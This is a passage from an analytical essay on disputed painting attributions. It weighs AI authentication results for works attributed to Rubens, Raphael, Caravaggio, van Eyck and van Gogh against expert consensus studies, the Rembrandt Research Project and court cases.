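| *The Lute Player*, Wildenstein collection | Caravaggio | 38% in favour | Christiansen accepts it |
| *Saint Francis*, Philadelphia | Jan van Eyck | 91% against | Museum keeps the attribution |
| *Saint Francis*, Turin | Jan van Eyck | 86% against | Disputed |
| Self-portrait, Oslo | Van Gogh | 97% in favour | Van Gogh Museum accepts it |
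| Portrait of the Marqués de Leganés | Van Dyck | 79% against | Büttner also rejects it |

### Samson and Delilah

Rubens certainly painted a *Samson and Delilah* for the Antwerp patron Nicolaas Rockox in 1609 or 1610. Jacob Matham engraved it, and Frans Francken the Younger included it in a painting of a banquet at Rockox's house. It disappeared after Rockox died in 1640. According to Art Law & More's *Artificial Intelligence used in art attributions*, the painting now in London surfaced in 1929 attributed to Gerrit van Honthorst, and the scholar Ludwig Burchard certified it as a Rubens. The National Gallery bought it in 1980 for £2.5 million.

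People doubted the painting long before anyone tested it with a neural network. It crops Samson's foot, which the engraving and Francken's painting do not. After Burchard died in 1960, it emerged that he had misattributed paintings for money. The Guardian's *A £2.5m dud?* (2025) reports that Katarzyna Krzyżagórska-Pisarek, a Rubens scholar who rejects the painting, has found that at least 75 of Burchard's Rubens attributions have since been demoted. His certificate is therefore weak evidence for the attribution, though this doesn't show that the painting is a copy.

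In 2021 Art Recognition reported a 91.78% probability that somebody other than Rubens had painted the picture. Popovici said the company had repeated the analysis and that it had classified every patch as fake with a probability above 90%. All the patches came from the same painting and went through the same method, so they could all be wrong together if the network had learned the wrong thing about Rubens or the photograph had misleading colours. Repeating the analysis would not reveal such an error.

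The company also analysed another Rubens in the National Gallery, *A View of Het Steen in the Early Morning*, and got 98.76% in favour of Rubens. This test is informative only if the company had left the picture out of training. Even then, it shows that the network recognised one landscape from 1636, while the disputed picture is a figure scene from about 25 years earlier. Neil MacGregor, a former director of the gallery, had already argued that *Samson and Delilah* was very different from Rubens's later works but not from others of its period. A network trained mainly on later pictures might therefore reject it even if it is genuine.

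Elgammal and Finnefrock (2021), who develop technical methods for attribution, wrote in *Is AI really ready to solve the problems that have had art historians stumped?* that they could not take the result at face value without a detailed, peer-reviewed account of the method. They also warned of shortcuts based on the camera or the image compression. The Het Steen result partly addresses the concern about shortcuts if the photographs of the two paintings came from the same source. *Can machines do art history?* (Lawson-Tancred, 2021) reports that some journalists also noticed the lack of a paper.

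The gallery's own evidence was easier for outsiders to examine. In *'Samson and Delilah'*, Plesters (1983) used X-rays and microscopic paint samples to work out how the painter had built up the picture, and anyone can download the study. Such evidence bears directly on several critics' claim that the painting is a twentieth-century copy, but is less useful for telling Rubens from a contemporary who used the same materials.

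However, any panel maker's mark was lost when somebody planed the original panel down to about 3 mm and glued it to modern blockboard. The gallery says this happened before 1980, but an art historian's condition report from before the sale described a well-preserved panel 25 to 40 mm thick. Christopher Brown, the curator responsible for the painting in the 1980s, told the Guardian that the gallery had added the backing, then withdrew the remark when the gallery disagreed. The loss matters whoever was responsible, because a maker's mark from after about 1609 would have been strong evidence that the painting was a copy.

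The gallery has not changed its position. It told Holland that an extensive study with the latest imaging techniques supported the attribution, and its annual review lists a new 2025 catalogue entry on the painting. The gallery also says that no Rubens specialist has ever doubted the picture, but this is true only if Krzyżagórska-Pisarek is not counted as a specialist. In *The National Gallery's 'Samson and Delilah'*, the In Rubens' Name campaigners dispute the new research and call for the public debate that the gallery promised in 1997. Popovici said the gallery "didn't want to talk" to her about her findings.

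### A second network accepts the painting

In November 2025 Afifi and colleagues published the opposite verdict on *Samson and Delilah*, accepting it as a Rubens. They collected 85 works by Rubens and 56 by other painters, including van Dyck and Jordaens, and trained five networks on the same 113 of them. They adjusted every photograph to about 5 pixels per millimetre, so that each square tile showed an area of the painting about 10 cm across. *Samson and Delilah* received a combined score of 0.6547, just above the acceptance threshold of 0.6080, and 255 of its 380 tiles passed.

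The test set had only 14 paintings, nine by Rubens and five by others. The reported accuracy of about 85% presumably means that the system classified 12 correctly. A program that answered "Rubens" every time would have got nine right. A system with a true accuracy of 65% would get 12 or more right by chance about one time in twelve.

The threshold is uncertain too, because the researchers set it using another 14 paintings. If they had set it at 0.66, *Samson and Delilah* would have failed.

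It is also unclear whether the networks were trained on the painting itself, because the study does not list its training pictures. It describes them as works of undisputed authorship, which would seem to exclude *Samson and Delilah*, but it calls the painting both "disputed" and "well-documented". If the training set included the painting with the label "Rubens", the painting's passing score is almost worthless as evidence. The researchers could clear this up by publishing the list.

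The networks gave *Head of a Young Man* a score of 0.4310, which counted as a rejection, but the researchers still accept it as a Rubens. They explained that the training set had few close-up heads and few works from so early in his career, and they may well be right. But *Samson and Delilah* is also an early work, and the researchers say that restoration and its mixture of Italian influences lowered its score. Art Recognition's negative result could have the same causes. If a low score on an accepted painting can be put down to the network's limitations, a high score on another painting is only weak evidence that it is authentic.

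One of the researchers works for the company Art Discovery, and the acknowledgements state that the project "was carried out entirely in the interests of Art Discovery". The study doesn't explain what those interests were.

The study by Afifi and colleagues is the nearest thing to an outside replication of Art Recognition's most famous verdict, and it failed to replicate that verdict. Both groups trained networks on photographs of paintings by Rubens and similar artists, then used them to judge whether the same painting was his. Art Recognition found no patch that looked like his work, while Afifi and colleagues found that two-thirds of the tiles did. At least one of the two systems is badly wrong about this painting. Little has been published about Art Recognition's system, and the test of the other was small, so neither result should much change a judgment based on the documents and the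 paint.

### The de Brécy Tondo

The two computer analyses of the de Brécy Tondo, which also appeared to contradict each other, measured different things. Hassan Ugail at the University of Bradford used a network trained to recognise faces to compare the painting with Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*. The similarity scores were 97% for the Madonna's face and 86% for the child's. Ugail told Scientific American that such close matches showed that the same artist had made both pictures. He treats any two faces more than 75% similar as identical, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

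Developers train face recognition networks to ignore differences between photographs of the same person, such as the lighting or the angle of the head. Such a network may also ignore the differences between Raphael's brushwork and a copyist's. In *Two A.I. Models Produced Different Results When Authenticating a Raphael Painting*, Popovici put this objection to Ugail, who replied that "there is a point here" and acknowledged that his group had not tested known copies or Madonnas by other painters.

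Without those tests, the 97% similarity doesn't show whether Raphael or a careful copyist painted the Tondo, since both would try to reproduce the same face. The art historian Cammy Brothers even took the similarity as a reason to doubt that Raphael painted it, because the Tondo is not "in any interesting way a variation" on the *Sistine Madonna*. Timothy Benoy, honorary secretary of the trust that owns the Tondo, suggested that Raphael might have painted it first, to practise on canvas, which would also explain the similarity.

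Art Recognition's network, by contrast, looked for differences between Raphael's accepted works and imitations, and gave an 85% probability that the Tondo was not by him. This is much closer to the question people wanted answered, but it was still not a strong result by itself. Popovici said in *A question of attribution* (Harris, 2023) that the company had used an online image of the painting, so restoration or poor colour could have affected the score.

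Art Recognition's *Raphael* says that the company used more than 100 training images, compared with 49 accepted works in the Bradford group's later Raphael network, and that its contrast set, unlike Bradford's, included fake Madonnas. These are the company's own claims, but others can check them because it published the images and their documentation. An outsider can look for doubtful Raphaels, see which imitations are missing, or train a new network on the same pictures and test it on the Tondo. The dataset alone is not enough to rerun the company's own network, but it is much more than outsiders have for most of the company's verdicts.

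The painting remains disputed. In 2023 it was locked away, and Benoy said the next step would be to invite art experts to inspect it.

### The Bath of Diana

Rubens's original *Bath of Diana*, from about 1635, is lost. Specialists had long regarded a version in a French private collection as a copy. In March 2025 Popovici told a conference in Maastricht that Rubens had probably painted part of it. Popovici suggested that Rubens's workshop might have done the rest. According to Harris, the company divided the photograph into 29 patches. Ten had probabilities above 80%, eight were between 60% and 80%, seven were between 50% and 60%, which the company calls inconclusive, and four were below 50%.

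A low-scoring patch, however, does not necessarily show another painter's hand. In the study by Afifi and colleagues, seven of the 20 tiles in *Aurora Abducting Cephalus*, an oil sketch they accept as a Rubens, fell below the threshold, as did a third of the tiles in *Samson and Delilah*. They attributed the low scores to dark backgrounds, unfinished passages, restoration and tiles that cut through a form. Art Recognition uses a different network, so the figures are not directly comparable. But its map of *The Bath of Diana* could show who painted which parts only if the company had tested its patch scores on paintings whose division of labour is documented.

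The low scores are also in an unexpected place for a typical workshop picture. Popovici said the figure of Diana was not by Rubens, but if Rubens kept the faces and hands for himself, as Charney describes, he would be more likely to have painted Diana than the less important parts around her. A later restorer could have repainted her, or Rubens could have organised this commission differently.

Büttner rejected the conclusion. He chairs the Centrum Rubenianum in Antwerp, which produces the Rubens catalogue raisonné. He said a condition report made clear that the picture was "not the real thing". Other specialists could assess the physical evidence in such a report if they could read it. He also said the company's software was good but its results did not agree with Rubens scholarship, an objection that would rule out any machine correction of that scholarship.

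Popovici answered that the scholars had changed their own minds. She said the Rubenianum accepted a Rotterdam fragment of the composition in the 1990s but questioned it in a 2016 volume. Büttner now thinks the fragment may not be by Rubens, while the museum that displays it still describes it as his. This shows that the comparison works are uncertain too, but doubts about one version of a lost painting aren't evidence for the French one.

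### The Lute Player

Art Recognition had an unusual chance to compare similar pictures because there are three versions of *The Lute Player*. Scholars broadly accept the version in the Hermitage in St Petersburg. The company endorsed that version and the former Badminton picture, but gave the Wildenstein picture a score of only 38%.

Kallir reports that Keith Christiansen disputed both the upgrade and the demotion. He had defended the Wildenstein picture for decades. In the catalogue of a 1990 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum, he described its authorship and provenance as "beyond any doubt", according to Hyperallergic. In 2007 he wrote to Alfred Bader, the collecting partner of the London art historian Clovis Whitfield, that no modern scholar would ever consider the idea that Caravaggio had painted the Badminton picture. Whitfield, who had bought it in 2001, did consider it. Sotheby's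 had also favoured a different artist, suggesting in its 2001 catalogue that the painter was Carlo Magnone, a seventeenth-century artist's assistant. The Wildenstein picture also has critics, including the lute maker David Van Edwards.

Whitfield's documentary case relies partly on the 1642 biography, which describes a carafe of flowers with a window reflected in the water and dewdrops on the petals. The description is some evidence against the Wildenstein version, which has musical instruments instead of flowers. But the undisputed Hermitage picture also has flowers, so the description does not show that Caravaggio painted the scene with flowers twice.

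Art Recognition argues that its result and Whitfield's research reinforce each other because they use different kinds of evidence. This argument depends on its Caravaggio network being able to tell a Caravaggio from a faithful copy, which is doubtful because the network responds to composition as well as to colour and shape. If the training set included the Hermitage picture, as a set of verified Caravaggios presumably would, the network learned that composition as an example of his work. A good copy would then tend to score well, and the Wildenstein picture would score lower because its still life is different. The actual scores fit this explanation as well as they fit the company's. Retraining the network without any version of *The Lute Player* would help to decide between the two explanations.

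Far fewer than 100 paintings by Caravaggio survive, which adds to the doubt. In 2023 Popovici wrote that a training set should typically include at least 100 images of an artist's authentic works, and that a smaller one "should raise a red flag". The company can add cropped details and altered copies of the photographs, but these do not provide new examples of how he painted.

The scores are less decisive than the headlines, even if one ignores the calibration problem and treats them as probabilities. A 38% chance that Caravaggio painted the Wildenstein picture leaves a 62% chance that he did not. If the two verdicts are independent, the company has about a 53% chance of being right about both (0.857 × 0.62).

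In the interview *Noah Charney on AI art authentication and 85.7% Caravaggio* (Leeman), Charney, who advises the company, said he had needed it to explain what such a figure meant. He said it could mean that 85% of the painting was by Caravaggio, then described it as a probability from a comparison with accepted works, which is a very different claim. He also called any score from about 65% upwards "a safe bet", citing a company study of works that nobody doubts. Such a study can show how often genuine pictures score above 65%, but not how often copies do.

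Sotheby's has kept its description of the Badminton picture and says it has no reason to doubt the Wildenstein one. Art Recognition stands by its verdicts.

### Two panels of Saint Francis

Museums in Philadelphia and Turin own nearly identical small paintings of Saint Francis receiving the stigmata, the wounds of Christ. Both are traditionally attributed to Jan van Eyck, who died in 1441. The company Art Recognition, working with Tilburg University, rejected both attributions. Paint and Painting's *AI challenges attribution of two Van Eyck panels* reports scores of 91% against for Philadelphia and 86% against for Turin. As a control, the company analysed van Eyck's *Arnolfini Portrait* in London and got 89% in favour.

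Maximiliaan Martens, an art historian at Ghent University, made several objections. Van Eyck built up translucent layers of paint until the surface was almost smooth, so a network has few visible brushstrokes to compare. Only about 20 of his paintings survive. The Philadelphia picture is on vellum (animal skin), which could change its surface. Nearly six centuries of cleaning, retouching and darkening varnish could have altered all these works.

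The shortage of paintings is the most serious of these problems, because 20 works must serve for both training and testing. That number is even further below Popovici's own guideline than the number of Caravaggio's works. The vellum could help explain the Philadelphia score but not the Turin one, since the Turin picture is on a wooden panel. The effect of the smooth surface is harder to assess. The *Arnolfini Portrait* also has one and still scored 89%, which would count against Martens's objection if the company had kept the portrait out of training. Otherwise, the network may simply have recognised a picture from its training data.

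Till-Holger Borchert, a van Eyck specialist who directs a museum in Aachen, took the result as support for an existing theory that both panels came from van Eyck's workshop. His support makes the verdict more credible than it would be if no specialist found it plausible, but it is not a second finding, because the theory predates the result. Evidence that a panel is unlike van Eyck's accepted works also does not show whether it came from his workshop or from a later copyist.

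Charney's account differs from the published scores. He told Leeman that the Philadelphia panel was not by van Eyck but that the Turin one "turns out to be by him". The reported 86% against the Turin panel is probably more reliable, because Charney joined the company later and was speaking from memory. He also named Borchert as the sceptic who became the company's collaborator, whereas the company names Büttner. He said Borchert had recently published an article that used the network's results to interpret both panels.

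On its web page for *Saint Francis of Assisi Receiving the Stigmata*, the Philadelphia Museum of Art still names Jan van Eyck as the painter and praises his "microscopic technique".

### When the company and the experts agreed

Art Recognition's best result is probably the van Gogh self-portrait of 1889 in Oslo. Scholars had argued about it for years, partly because of its unusually dull colours. Harris reports that the company found 97% in favour a few weeks before specialists at the Van Gogh Museum in Amsterdam accepted the picture. The specialists attributed the colours to van Gogh's mental state.

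The order matters because a company that already knows the experts' answer can adjust its training set until the network gives the same one. The company apparently could not have done that here. The specialists' evidence from letters and materials was also independent of the network, so the result is a small but real success, though one correct answer to a yes-or-no question doesn't establish that the network is reliable.

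The disputed van Dyck portrait shows Diego Felipe de Guzmán, Marqués de Leganés, a Spanish commander. A securely attributed original is in the Tokyo Fuji Art Museum, and another version is in Madrid. Many scholars had judged the disputed version to be by van Dyck's workshop or a close follower before Art Recognition examined it, according to Art Recognition's *Anthony van Dyck’s Portrait of Don Felipe de Guzmán*.

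Büttner had been one of the company's harshest critics. He wrote in CODART's essay in October 2023 that its results could not justify an attribution or a demotion. The essay led to a collaboration, and he helped choose the accepted van Dycks for the training set. He then examined the portrait by traditional methods while the company ran its network. He concluded that it was not by van Dyck, and the network reached the same conclusion with a score of 79%. Büttner and the company published the results together in 2024.

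The company's claim that the network reached its conclusion "independently" is only partly true. Büttner did not supply the verdict on the portrait, but his judgment of what counts as a van Dyck helped shape what the network learned. Scholars' earlier doubts were also public, so nobody was predicting an unknown answer.

The network rejected the portrait even though it repeats a composition that van Dyck certainly invented. This is still some evidence that the company's networks do not automatically accept a picture because it resembles an original, which was the worry about *The Lute Player*. It doesn't remove that worry, because it comes from a different network and a different artist.

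### The argument over secrecy

Sharon Hecker demands that outsiders be able to repeat a study with the same data. This matters for interpreting the results as well as for judging the company's honesty. Without the training pictures, outsiders cannot tell whether they included a disputed painting or the original it copies. The answer could change the meaning of the results for *The Lute Player* and the *Arnolfini Portrait*, and it is also unknown for *Samson and Delilah* in the study by Afifi and colleagues.

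Popovici replies that the datasets are "the product of scholarly expertise". She told Holland that the company's art historians build them from catalogues, biographies and academic literature, and that this is the longest part of the process. Her reply addresses the concern that the machine works without art history, but not Hecker's objection. Scholars disagree about which works are genuine, so careful scholars could build different datasets and get different verdicts.

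Büttner's 2023 essay had already explained why the selection of images matters. Rubens left about 1,800 painted compositions and 800 oil sketches, and one company had said that around 200 images were normally enough, less than a tenth of that output. Rubens also prepared canvases differently from wooden panels, so a set consisting mostly of one could mislead a network about the other.

He was also concerned about resolution. The best available photograph of the *Great Last Judgment* in Munich, which is about six metres high, has only 30 pixels per square centimetre. Each pixel covers a square nearly 2 mm wide, so fine brushwork disappears. In a photograph of a small sketch, a pixel may cover less than a tenth of a millimetre. A network that compares the two is partly comparing the resolution of the photographs. Afifi and colleagues dealt with this by bringing every image to the same physical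 scale, which readers can confirm because they published the figure.

Charney says that Art Recognition is not a black box, because it describes its methods in computing journals. One example is "Art authentication with vision transformers", co-written with Eric Postma of Tilburg University. Such papers let other researchers judge the general approach, but not the network that assessed the Badminton picture. Popovici herself wrote in 2023 that the research behind such tools should pass scientific scrutiny before they reached the market. Guidelines she later wrote with colleagues called for transparency from developers.

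Publishing the data and the program would still not explain a verdict. Popovici believes her networks can detect some patterns that people can't, but admits she does not fully know which patterns they use. Connoisseurs such as the Pollock specialist Francis O'Connor also have trouble explaining their judgments. An unexplained judgment can be worth trusting if the person or network that made it has been right often enough on cases that others chose.

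Outsiders also cannot see the choices that an analyst makes. Charney told Leeman about a supposed Monet that the company's network had rejected. Staff then found an archive record of the restoration of a large area in the centre. When they left that area out, the network accepted the picture. The archive record is independent evidence, and leaving out restored paint is sensible. But if staff look for restorations only after a disappointing score, they will reverse some rejections and miss cases where a restorer's work helped a picture to pass. They could avoid this by deciding which areas to exclude before running the network.

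Hecker said she would be more comfortable with a university laboratory that had no large commercial interest. According to Holland, Art Recognition's customers often want to sell paintings they have inherited. Charney answers that the company charges for a service, as a conservation laboratory does, and gains nothing from either verdict. Even if no single verdict affects its fee, owners who hope for good news choose where to take their paintings, and a surprising verdict on a famous painting brings publicity. A Swiss auction house had already used the company's findings to support sales in 2024.

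An independent group could measure and publish how often the company's program is wrong without revealing trade secrets. The group would photograph paintings whose makers are established by documents, together with copies and forgeries, and send the company the images without the answers. Afterwards it would have to check that none of the pictures, or other versions of them, had been in the training set. For van Eyck, with about 20 surviving paintings, there might never be enough for a convincing test.

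## Tests of the experts' own reliability

The specialists who dispute Art Recognition's verdicts could take the same kind of test as its program. Their disagreement counts against the program only if they are usually right about such pictures. Famous mistakes, such as Bredius's endorsement of a van Meegeren as a Vermeer, do not show how often experts are right. Researchers have learned a little more by asking experts the same question twice, and catalogues record how opinions of hundreds of paintings changed over decades. This evidence measures consistency, not accuracy. Experts who contradict their earlier judgment were wrong at least once, but experts who repeat it may have been wrong both times.

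### Two portraits of the young Rembrandt

The Mauritshuis in The Hague and the Germanisches Nationalmuseum in Nuremberg own nearly identical portraits from about 1629 of Rembrandt wearing a gorget, a piece of armour for the throat. Until the late 1990s, scholars generally took the Hague picture for the original and the Nuremberg one for a pupil's copy. Then Edwin Buijsen and Jørgen Wadum studied both and reversed the attributions. According to Rulkens, van Eyghen and colleagues in *Exploring the strengths and limitations of replication in the humanities*, the reversal began with the discovery of a drawing beneath the paint of the Hague picture, of a kind Rembrandt was not known to make.

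That argument is partly circular. If scholars reject every picture with a drawing underneath, they will never find an accepted Rembrandt that has one. But the drawing also looked as if somebody had transferred the image from another picture, which is evidence of copying whether or not Rembrandt usually made such drawings. The researchers then compared the two paintings and consulted other experts.

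Rulkens, Peels and colleagues repeated the study in *The attribution of two portraits of Rembrandt revisited* (2025). They asked whether Rembrandt painted the Hague version, whether he painted the Nuremberg version, and how the two are related. The original researchers had not written a formal protocol, so the team reconstructed the procedure from publications, archives and interviews. The team publicly registered its own plan in advance.

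The team repeated the original study in two ways. One followed it as closely as possible. The other used newer techniques, including a scan that maps the chemical elements in the paint, and a new expert meeting with both pictures in the room. Both supported the original conclusions that Rembrandt painted the Nuremberg portrait and that the Hague one is a copy from his studio. The experts still do not know who made the copy, but the Mauritshuis considers Gerrit Dou, Rembrandt's first pupil in Leiden, the most likely candidate.

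Domínguez-Delmás (2025), in *A replication study in dendrochronology*, checked the tree-ring measurements from the 1990s and then measured the panels again from digital photographs. Both approaches confirmed that the Nuremberg panel came from the same oak as a panel in the Rijksmuseum. Because the original measurements still existed, the check also found errors in them, which the new measurements corrected. Better reference data gave more accurate felling dates.

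The replication was not fully independent. Buijsen was a member of the team and Wadum sat on its advisory committee, according to the slides for *Two portraits of Rembrandt revisited* (Rulkens, 2024). The Rembrandt scholars at the new meeting presumably knew the conclusion that Buijsen and Wadum had published 25 years earlier. The result is good evidence that better equipment and a second look did not overturn that conclusion, but weaker evidence that experts who had never heard it would have reached it.

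### How the consensus meeting works

Charlotte Rulkens, an art historian and curator, developed the procedure for the new meeting with her colleagues. They call it the Attribution Expert Consensus Meeting. Four Rembrandt scholars took part, with different kinds of expertise in art history and the technical study of paintings. Rulkens, Peels and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Consensus Methods In The Humanities*, and Rulkens's slides describe the steps:

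1. The experts comment on the protocol and agree to it before the meeting. They all receive the same file of evidence.
2. Each expert assesses the paintings individually and fills in a form, giving an answer to each question and a percentage for how certain they are.
3. The researchers interview each expert about the reasons.
4. The experts discuss the paintings as a group, led by an independent chair.
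5. Each expert fills in a second form, which shows whether the discussion changed any answers, and explains the reasons in another interview.
6. The group holds a joint debriefing. The researchers then sort the experts' arguments by question.

The experts write down their judgments before the discussion, so a junior scholar cannot simply wait to hear what the most senior one thinks. If three experts accept a painting and one rejects it, the forms also record the dissenter's answer, certainty and reasons. Rulkens says in VU Amsterdam's *PhD defence C.C.S. Rulkens* that people often perceive expert judgment as a "black box", and that her approach makes it easier to discuss. Outsiders can check some of the recorded reasons, such as a claim about a drawing under the paint, even if they cannot judge the brushwork.

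The organisers defined consensus as agreement by at least three of the four experts. The experts could answer that Rembrandt had painted a picture, painted part of it or not painted it. This made consensus a low bar, since four people choosing among those answers at random would reach it for a given picture one time in three. But all four experts agreed about both pictures, and random answers would produce that agreement on a single picture only one time in 27.

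Unanimity is much stronger evidence if the experts' errors are independent. Suppose a picture is equally likely to be genuine or not, and each of four experts is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four are right about 41% of the time (0.8⁴) and all four are wrong about 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴), so a unanimous verdict is right in more than 99% of cases. If instead they all learned the same wrong ideas from the same books, they always agree, and their unanimous verdict is right only 80% of the time.

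Real experts fall somewhere in between. Private forms limit how much experts influence each other during the meeting, but the four scholars had learned what a Rembrandt looks like from largely the same accepted paintings, and they received the same file. *Expert Consensus Methods In The Humanities* itself warns that experts in full agreement can be wrong.

Any Rembrandt scholar would recognise these two portraits, so the meeting was not a blind test either. To find out how often the experts are right, someone would have to give them the same blind test that Art Recognition's program needs, with less familiar pictures.

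### A Rubens altarpiece

Rulkens used the procedure again for *Enthroned Madonna Adored by Saints*, a large altarpiece in the Royal Museum of Fine Arts in Antwerp (KMSKA). Her dissertation, *Rembrandt and Rubens Revisited* (2026), explains that the aim this time was to document a current attribution well enough for others to repeat the work later. The experts agreed that Rubens had painted part of the picture and were on average 93.8% certain, according to VU Amsterdam's *Original works by Rembrandt and Rubens* (2026). They did not fully agree about specific parts.

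The 93.8% measures confidence, not how often the experts are right, and in this it resembles an uncalibrated network's score. The question was also fairly easy, because "partly by Rubens" is correct whether he painted a single head or nearly everything. The experts disagreed at the level of detail where Art Recognition's patch scores for *The Bath of Diana* are meant to be informative. This suggests that specialists could not supply reliable answers for testing such scores.

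The museum described the outcome in stronger terms. KMSKA's press release *Enthroned Madonna shines again* (2025) reports that a panel of experts concluded that Rubens himself painted most of the final work. The two descriptions are compatible, but the press release omits that the experts disagreed about individual parts.

### The Rembrandt Research Project

Two meetings about three paintings are weak evidence about experts in general. Catalogues of Rembrandt's work cover far more pictures. The dealer John Smith listed 588 paintings in the nineteenth century, about half of which he knew only from records, according to The Rembrandt Database's *Oeuvre catalogues*. *The Rembrandt Research Project and its denouement* (White 2015) gives the totals for five later scholars.

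| Scholar | Year | Paintings accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kurt Bauch | 1966 | 560 |
| Horst Gerson | 1968 | 420 |
| Gary Schwartz | 1985 | 348 |
| Christian Tümpel | 1986 | 265 |
| Ernst van de Wetering | 2014 | 349 |

White warns that the totals are not strictly comparable because, for example, van de Wetering attributes some pictures partly to the studio. This probably explains why other sources put van de Wetering's total at 340 or 350. Even so, Tümpel accepted fewer than half as many paintings as Bauch had 20 years earlier, and van de Wetering accepted about a third more than Tümpel.

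Van de Wetering had been a junior member of the Rembrandt Research Project, which a group of Dutch art historians founded in 1968 to examine all the known paintings. Its first three volumes, published between 1982 and 1989, covered works up to 1642. The group put each picture into category A (accepted), B (uncertain) or C (rejected), and accepted 146. The National Gallery of Art in Washington once put the project's total at around 250, which must include paintings from after 1642. Gerson had already cut 140 pictures from Bauch's list before the project published anything, so the project was responsible for only part of the decline.

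The members disagreed about how much Rembrandt's style could vary. Josua Bruyn, the dominant member, believed that it changed from one period to the next but stayed largely uniform within each, so a picture that did not fit its period was suspect. For example, the group examined three small pictures on gilded copper that Rembrandt may have painted at about the same time. Because the three differed in style, the group put two in the uncertain category. Scholars now accept all three.

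Bruyn's rule counted variety as evidence against a painting, and the group's procedure treated disagreement the same way. The group decided by majority, so a member who thought a picture was authentic could be outvoted. If the members remained unsure, the picture went into category B and was not counted as accepted. According to Artnet News' *70 New Rembrandt Paintings Discovered*, Van de Wetering later said that the group had had too strong a "tendency to say no" and called its democratic decisions "unjust". One of the pictures he and the others disagreed about was a portrait of a young woman in Washington. In 1993 the four older members withdrew, and he took over.

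Majority voting is probably not the main explanation for the mistakes. If each of five members had a 30% chance of wrongly doubting a genuine picture, and their errors were independent, a majority would doubt it only about 16% of the time. Voting gives no such protection when all the members apply the same overly strict norms. In his foreword to *Rembrandt's Paintings Revisited*, van de Wetering blames those norms and writes that the arguments behind many of the rejections were surprisingly shallow.

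In his 2014 survey, he reinstated 44 of the early paintings that the project had rejected or seriously doubted, and 26 later ones that Gerson, Tümpel or museum curators had rejected. One of the 44 was a *Flight into Egypt* in Tours, which the project had rejected largely because of his own arguments.

If van de Wetering was right about all 44 pictures, and the project was right about the 146 it accepted, then the project had rejected or doubted 44 of 190 genuine Rembrandts, or roughly 23%. If he was wrong about the 44, the errors are in his later list. Either way, leading specialists disagreed about a large share of the pictures they had studied for years. A network trained on the project's list in 1990 would have learned from different labels than one trained on his.

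There were good reasons for some of the changes. Owners had cleaned and examined many of the pictures since the 1980s, and X-ray and infrared images had improved. Van de Wetering also combined several kinds of evidence, including painting technique and workshop practice, while the older members had relied mainly on style and quality. Late in life, Bruyn came to agree that Rembrandt could have worked in a range of styles within one period.

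But the final list was the judgment of one man. White welcomed this, preferring a single authority to "five scholars prey to the dangers of a group mentality". Schwartz (2016), in *On Rembrandtness. The Rembrandt Research Project Revisited*, reports that van de Wetering announced at the book's presentation that he had ended the uncertainty about Rembrandt attributions. Schwartz objects that this was "not his judgment to make". In the book itself, however, van de Wetering writes that he does not consider it definitive.

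### Vision of Zacharias in the Temple

The 2014 list left out at least one picture that the Rijksmuseum now accepts. *Vision of Zacharias in the Temple*, dated 1633, was in a major Rembrandt exhibition in 1898, but in 1960 scholars excluded it from his work. A private collector bought it the next year. Gerson doubted the attribution in 1969 and the Rembrandt Research Project rejected it in 1986, both without seeing the painting, according to Smithsonian magazine's *They Joked About Discovering a Forgotten Masterpiece*.

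The collector's children asked the museum which lesser artist had made the painting. Jonathan Bikker, a curator there, receives about two emails a week from people who think they own a Rembrandt, and says that 99% of them are wrong. The children's inquiry interested him enough that he asked to see the painting. He and the researcher Petria Noble examined it for two years, and in March 2026 the museum announced that it was by Rembrandt. According to The Art Newspaper, Bikker and Noble concluded that earlier scholars had gone wrong by relying on photographs.

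The Rijksmuseum's *A new Rembrandt discovered* sets out the evidence. The pigments, including lead-tin yellow and bone black, all appear in other Rembrandts of the period. Tree rings date the panel to between 1625 and 1640, which fits the date on the picture. Scans of the elements in the paint showed that the artist first painted a larger censer on the altar and then made it smaller, a change a copyist would have had no reason to make. The artist added the signature while the paint was still wet.

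Each of these findings also fits a painting by a pupil in Rembrandt's studio, since a pupil inventing a composition would make changes too. Even a genuine signature does not prove that the master made the painting. The Mauritshuis's *Rembrandt?* (2025) describes a *Study of an Old Man* that Rembrandt almost certainly signed himself in wet paint. The museum's experts still concluded that someone in his studio had painted it, because the eyes are patchy and the nose is poorly defined. Masters sometimes signed their pupils' work to help it sell.

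Another picture in the same study, a small head of an old man, has changes beneath the surface and is painted on a panel from the same tree as those of two accepted Rembrandts. The press release leaves its authorship open. The museum's exhibition page, also called *Rembrandt?*, instead attributes that head to a studio employee and leaves the authorship of the *Study of an Old Man* open, perhaps because somebody swapped the two verdicts.

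Bikker told Canadian radio that comparing a picture's brushstrokes and paint layers with those of undisputed works shows that it is by Rembrandt, while matching materials do not. The scans and tree rings removed several reasons for doubt, but the experts still relied on connoisseurship for the final step, this time with the painting in front of them.

Otis (2026) calls the result conclusive in *The Art and Science of Reattributing a Rembrandt*, which is too strong for a judgment about brushwork. The Rijksmuseum also benefits from the result, since the owners have placed the picture there on long-term loan. But the loan now lets specialists who disagree compare the painting itself with the museum's other Rembrandts, a comparison that Gerson and the Rembrandt Research Project never made.

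## Court rulings, sales and authentication boards

Most disagreements about attribution stay among scholars, but they can end in a lawsuit when a sale or refund is at stake. In the Wacker trial and van Beuningen's lawsuit, the courts agreed with conclusions about forgery that scholars still accept. Five other well-known cases were decided on narrower questions than who made the work.

| Case | Question for the court | Outcome | Did it establish who made the work? |
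|---|---|---|---|
| *Hahn v. Duveen*, 1929 | Did a dealer wrongly call a painting a copy and so spoil its sale? | Hung jury, then a payment | No |
| *Greenberg Gallery v. Bauman*, 1993 | Could the buyers prove that a mobile was not the Calder they had paid for? | Buyers lost | The judge thought it probably genuine |
| *Thome v. Calder Foundation*, 2009 | Must a foundation give an opinion on a work? | Owner lost | No |
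| *Thwaytes v. Sotheby's*, 2015 | Was the auction house careless? | Owner lost | No |
| *Sotheby's v. Mark Weiss Limited*, 2019–2020 | Must the sellers repay the price of a supposed Frans Hals? | Sellers had to pay | No |

### The jury in Hahn v. Duveen

In 1920 Andrée Hahn was negotiating to sell a portrait to a museum in Kansas City as the work of Leonardo da Vinci. A reporter asked the art dealer Joseph Duveen about it. Duveen, who had not examined the picture, called it a copy and said the original, *La Belle Ferronnière*, was in the Louvre. "Leonardo never made a replica of his work," he added, according to Time's *Art* pages. The museum ended the negotiations, and Hahn sued Duveen over the lost sale.

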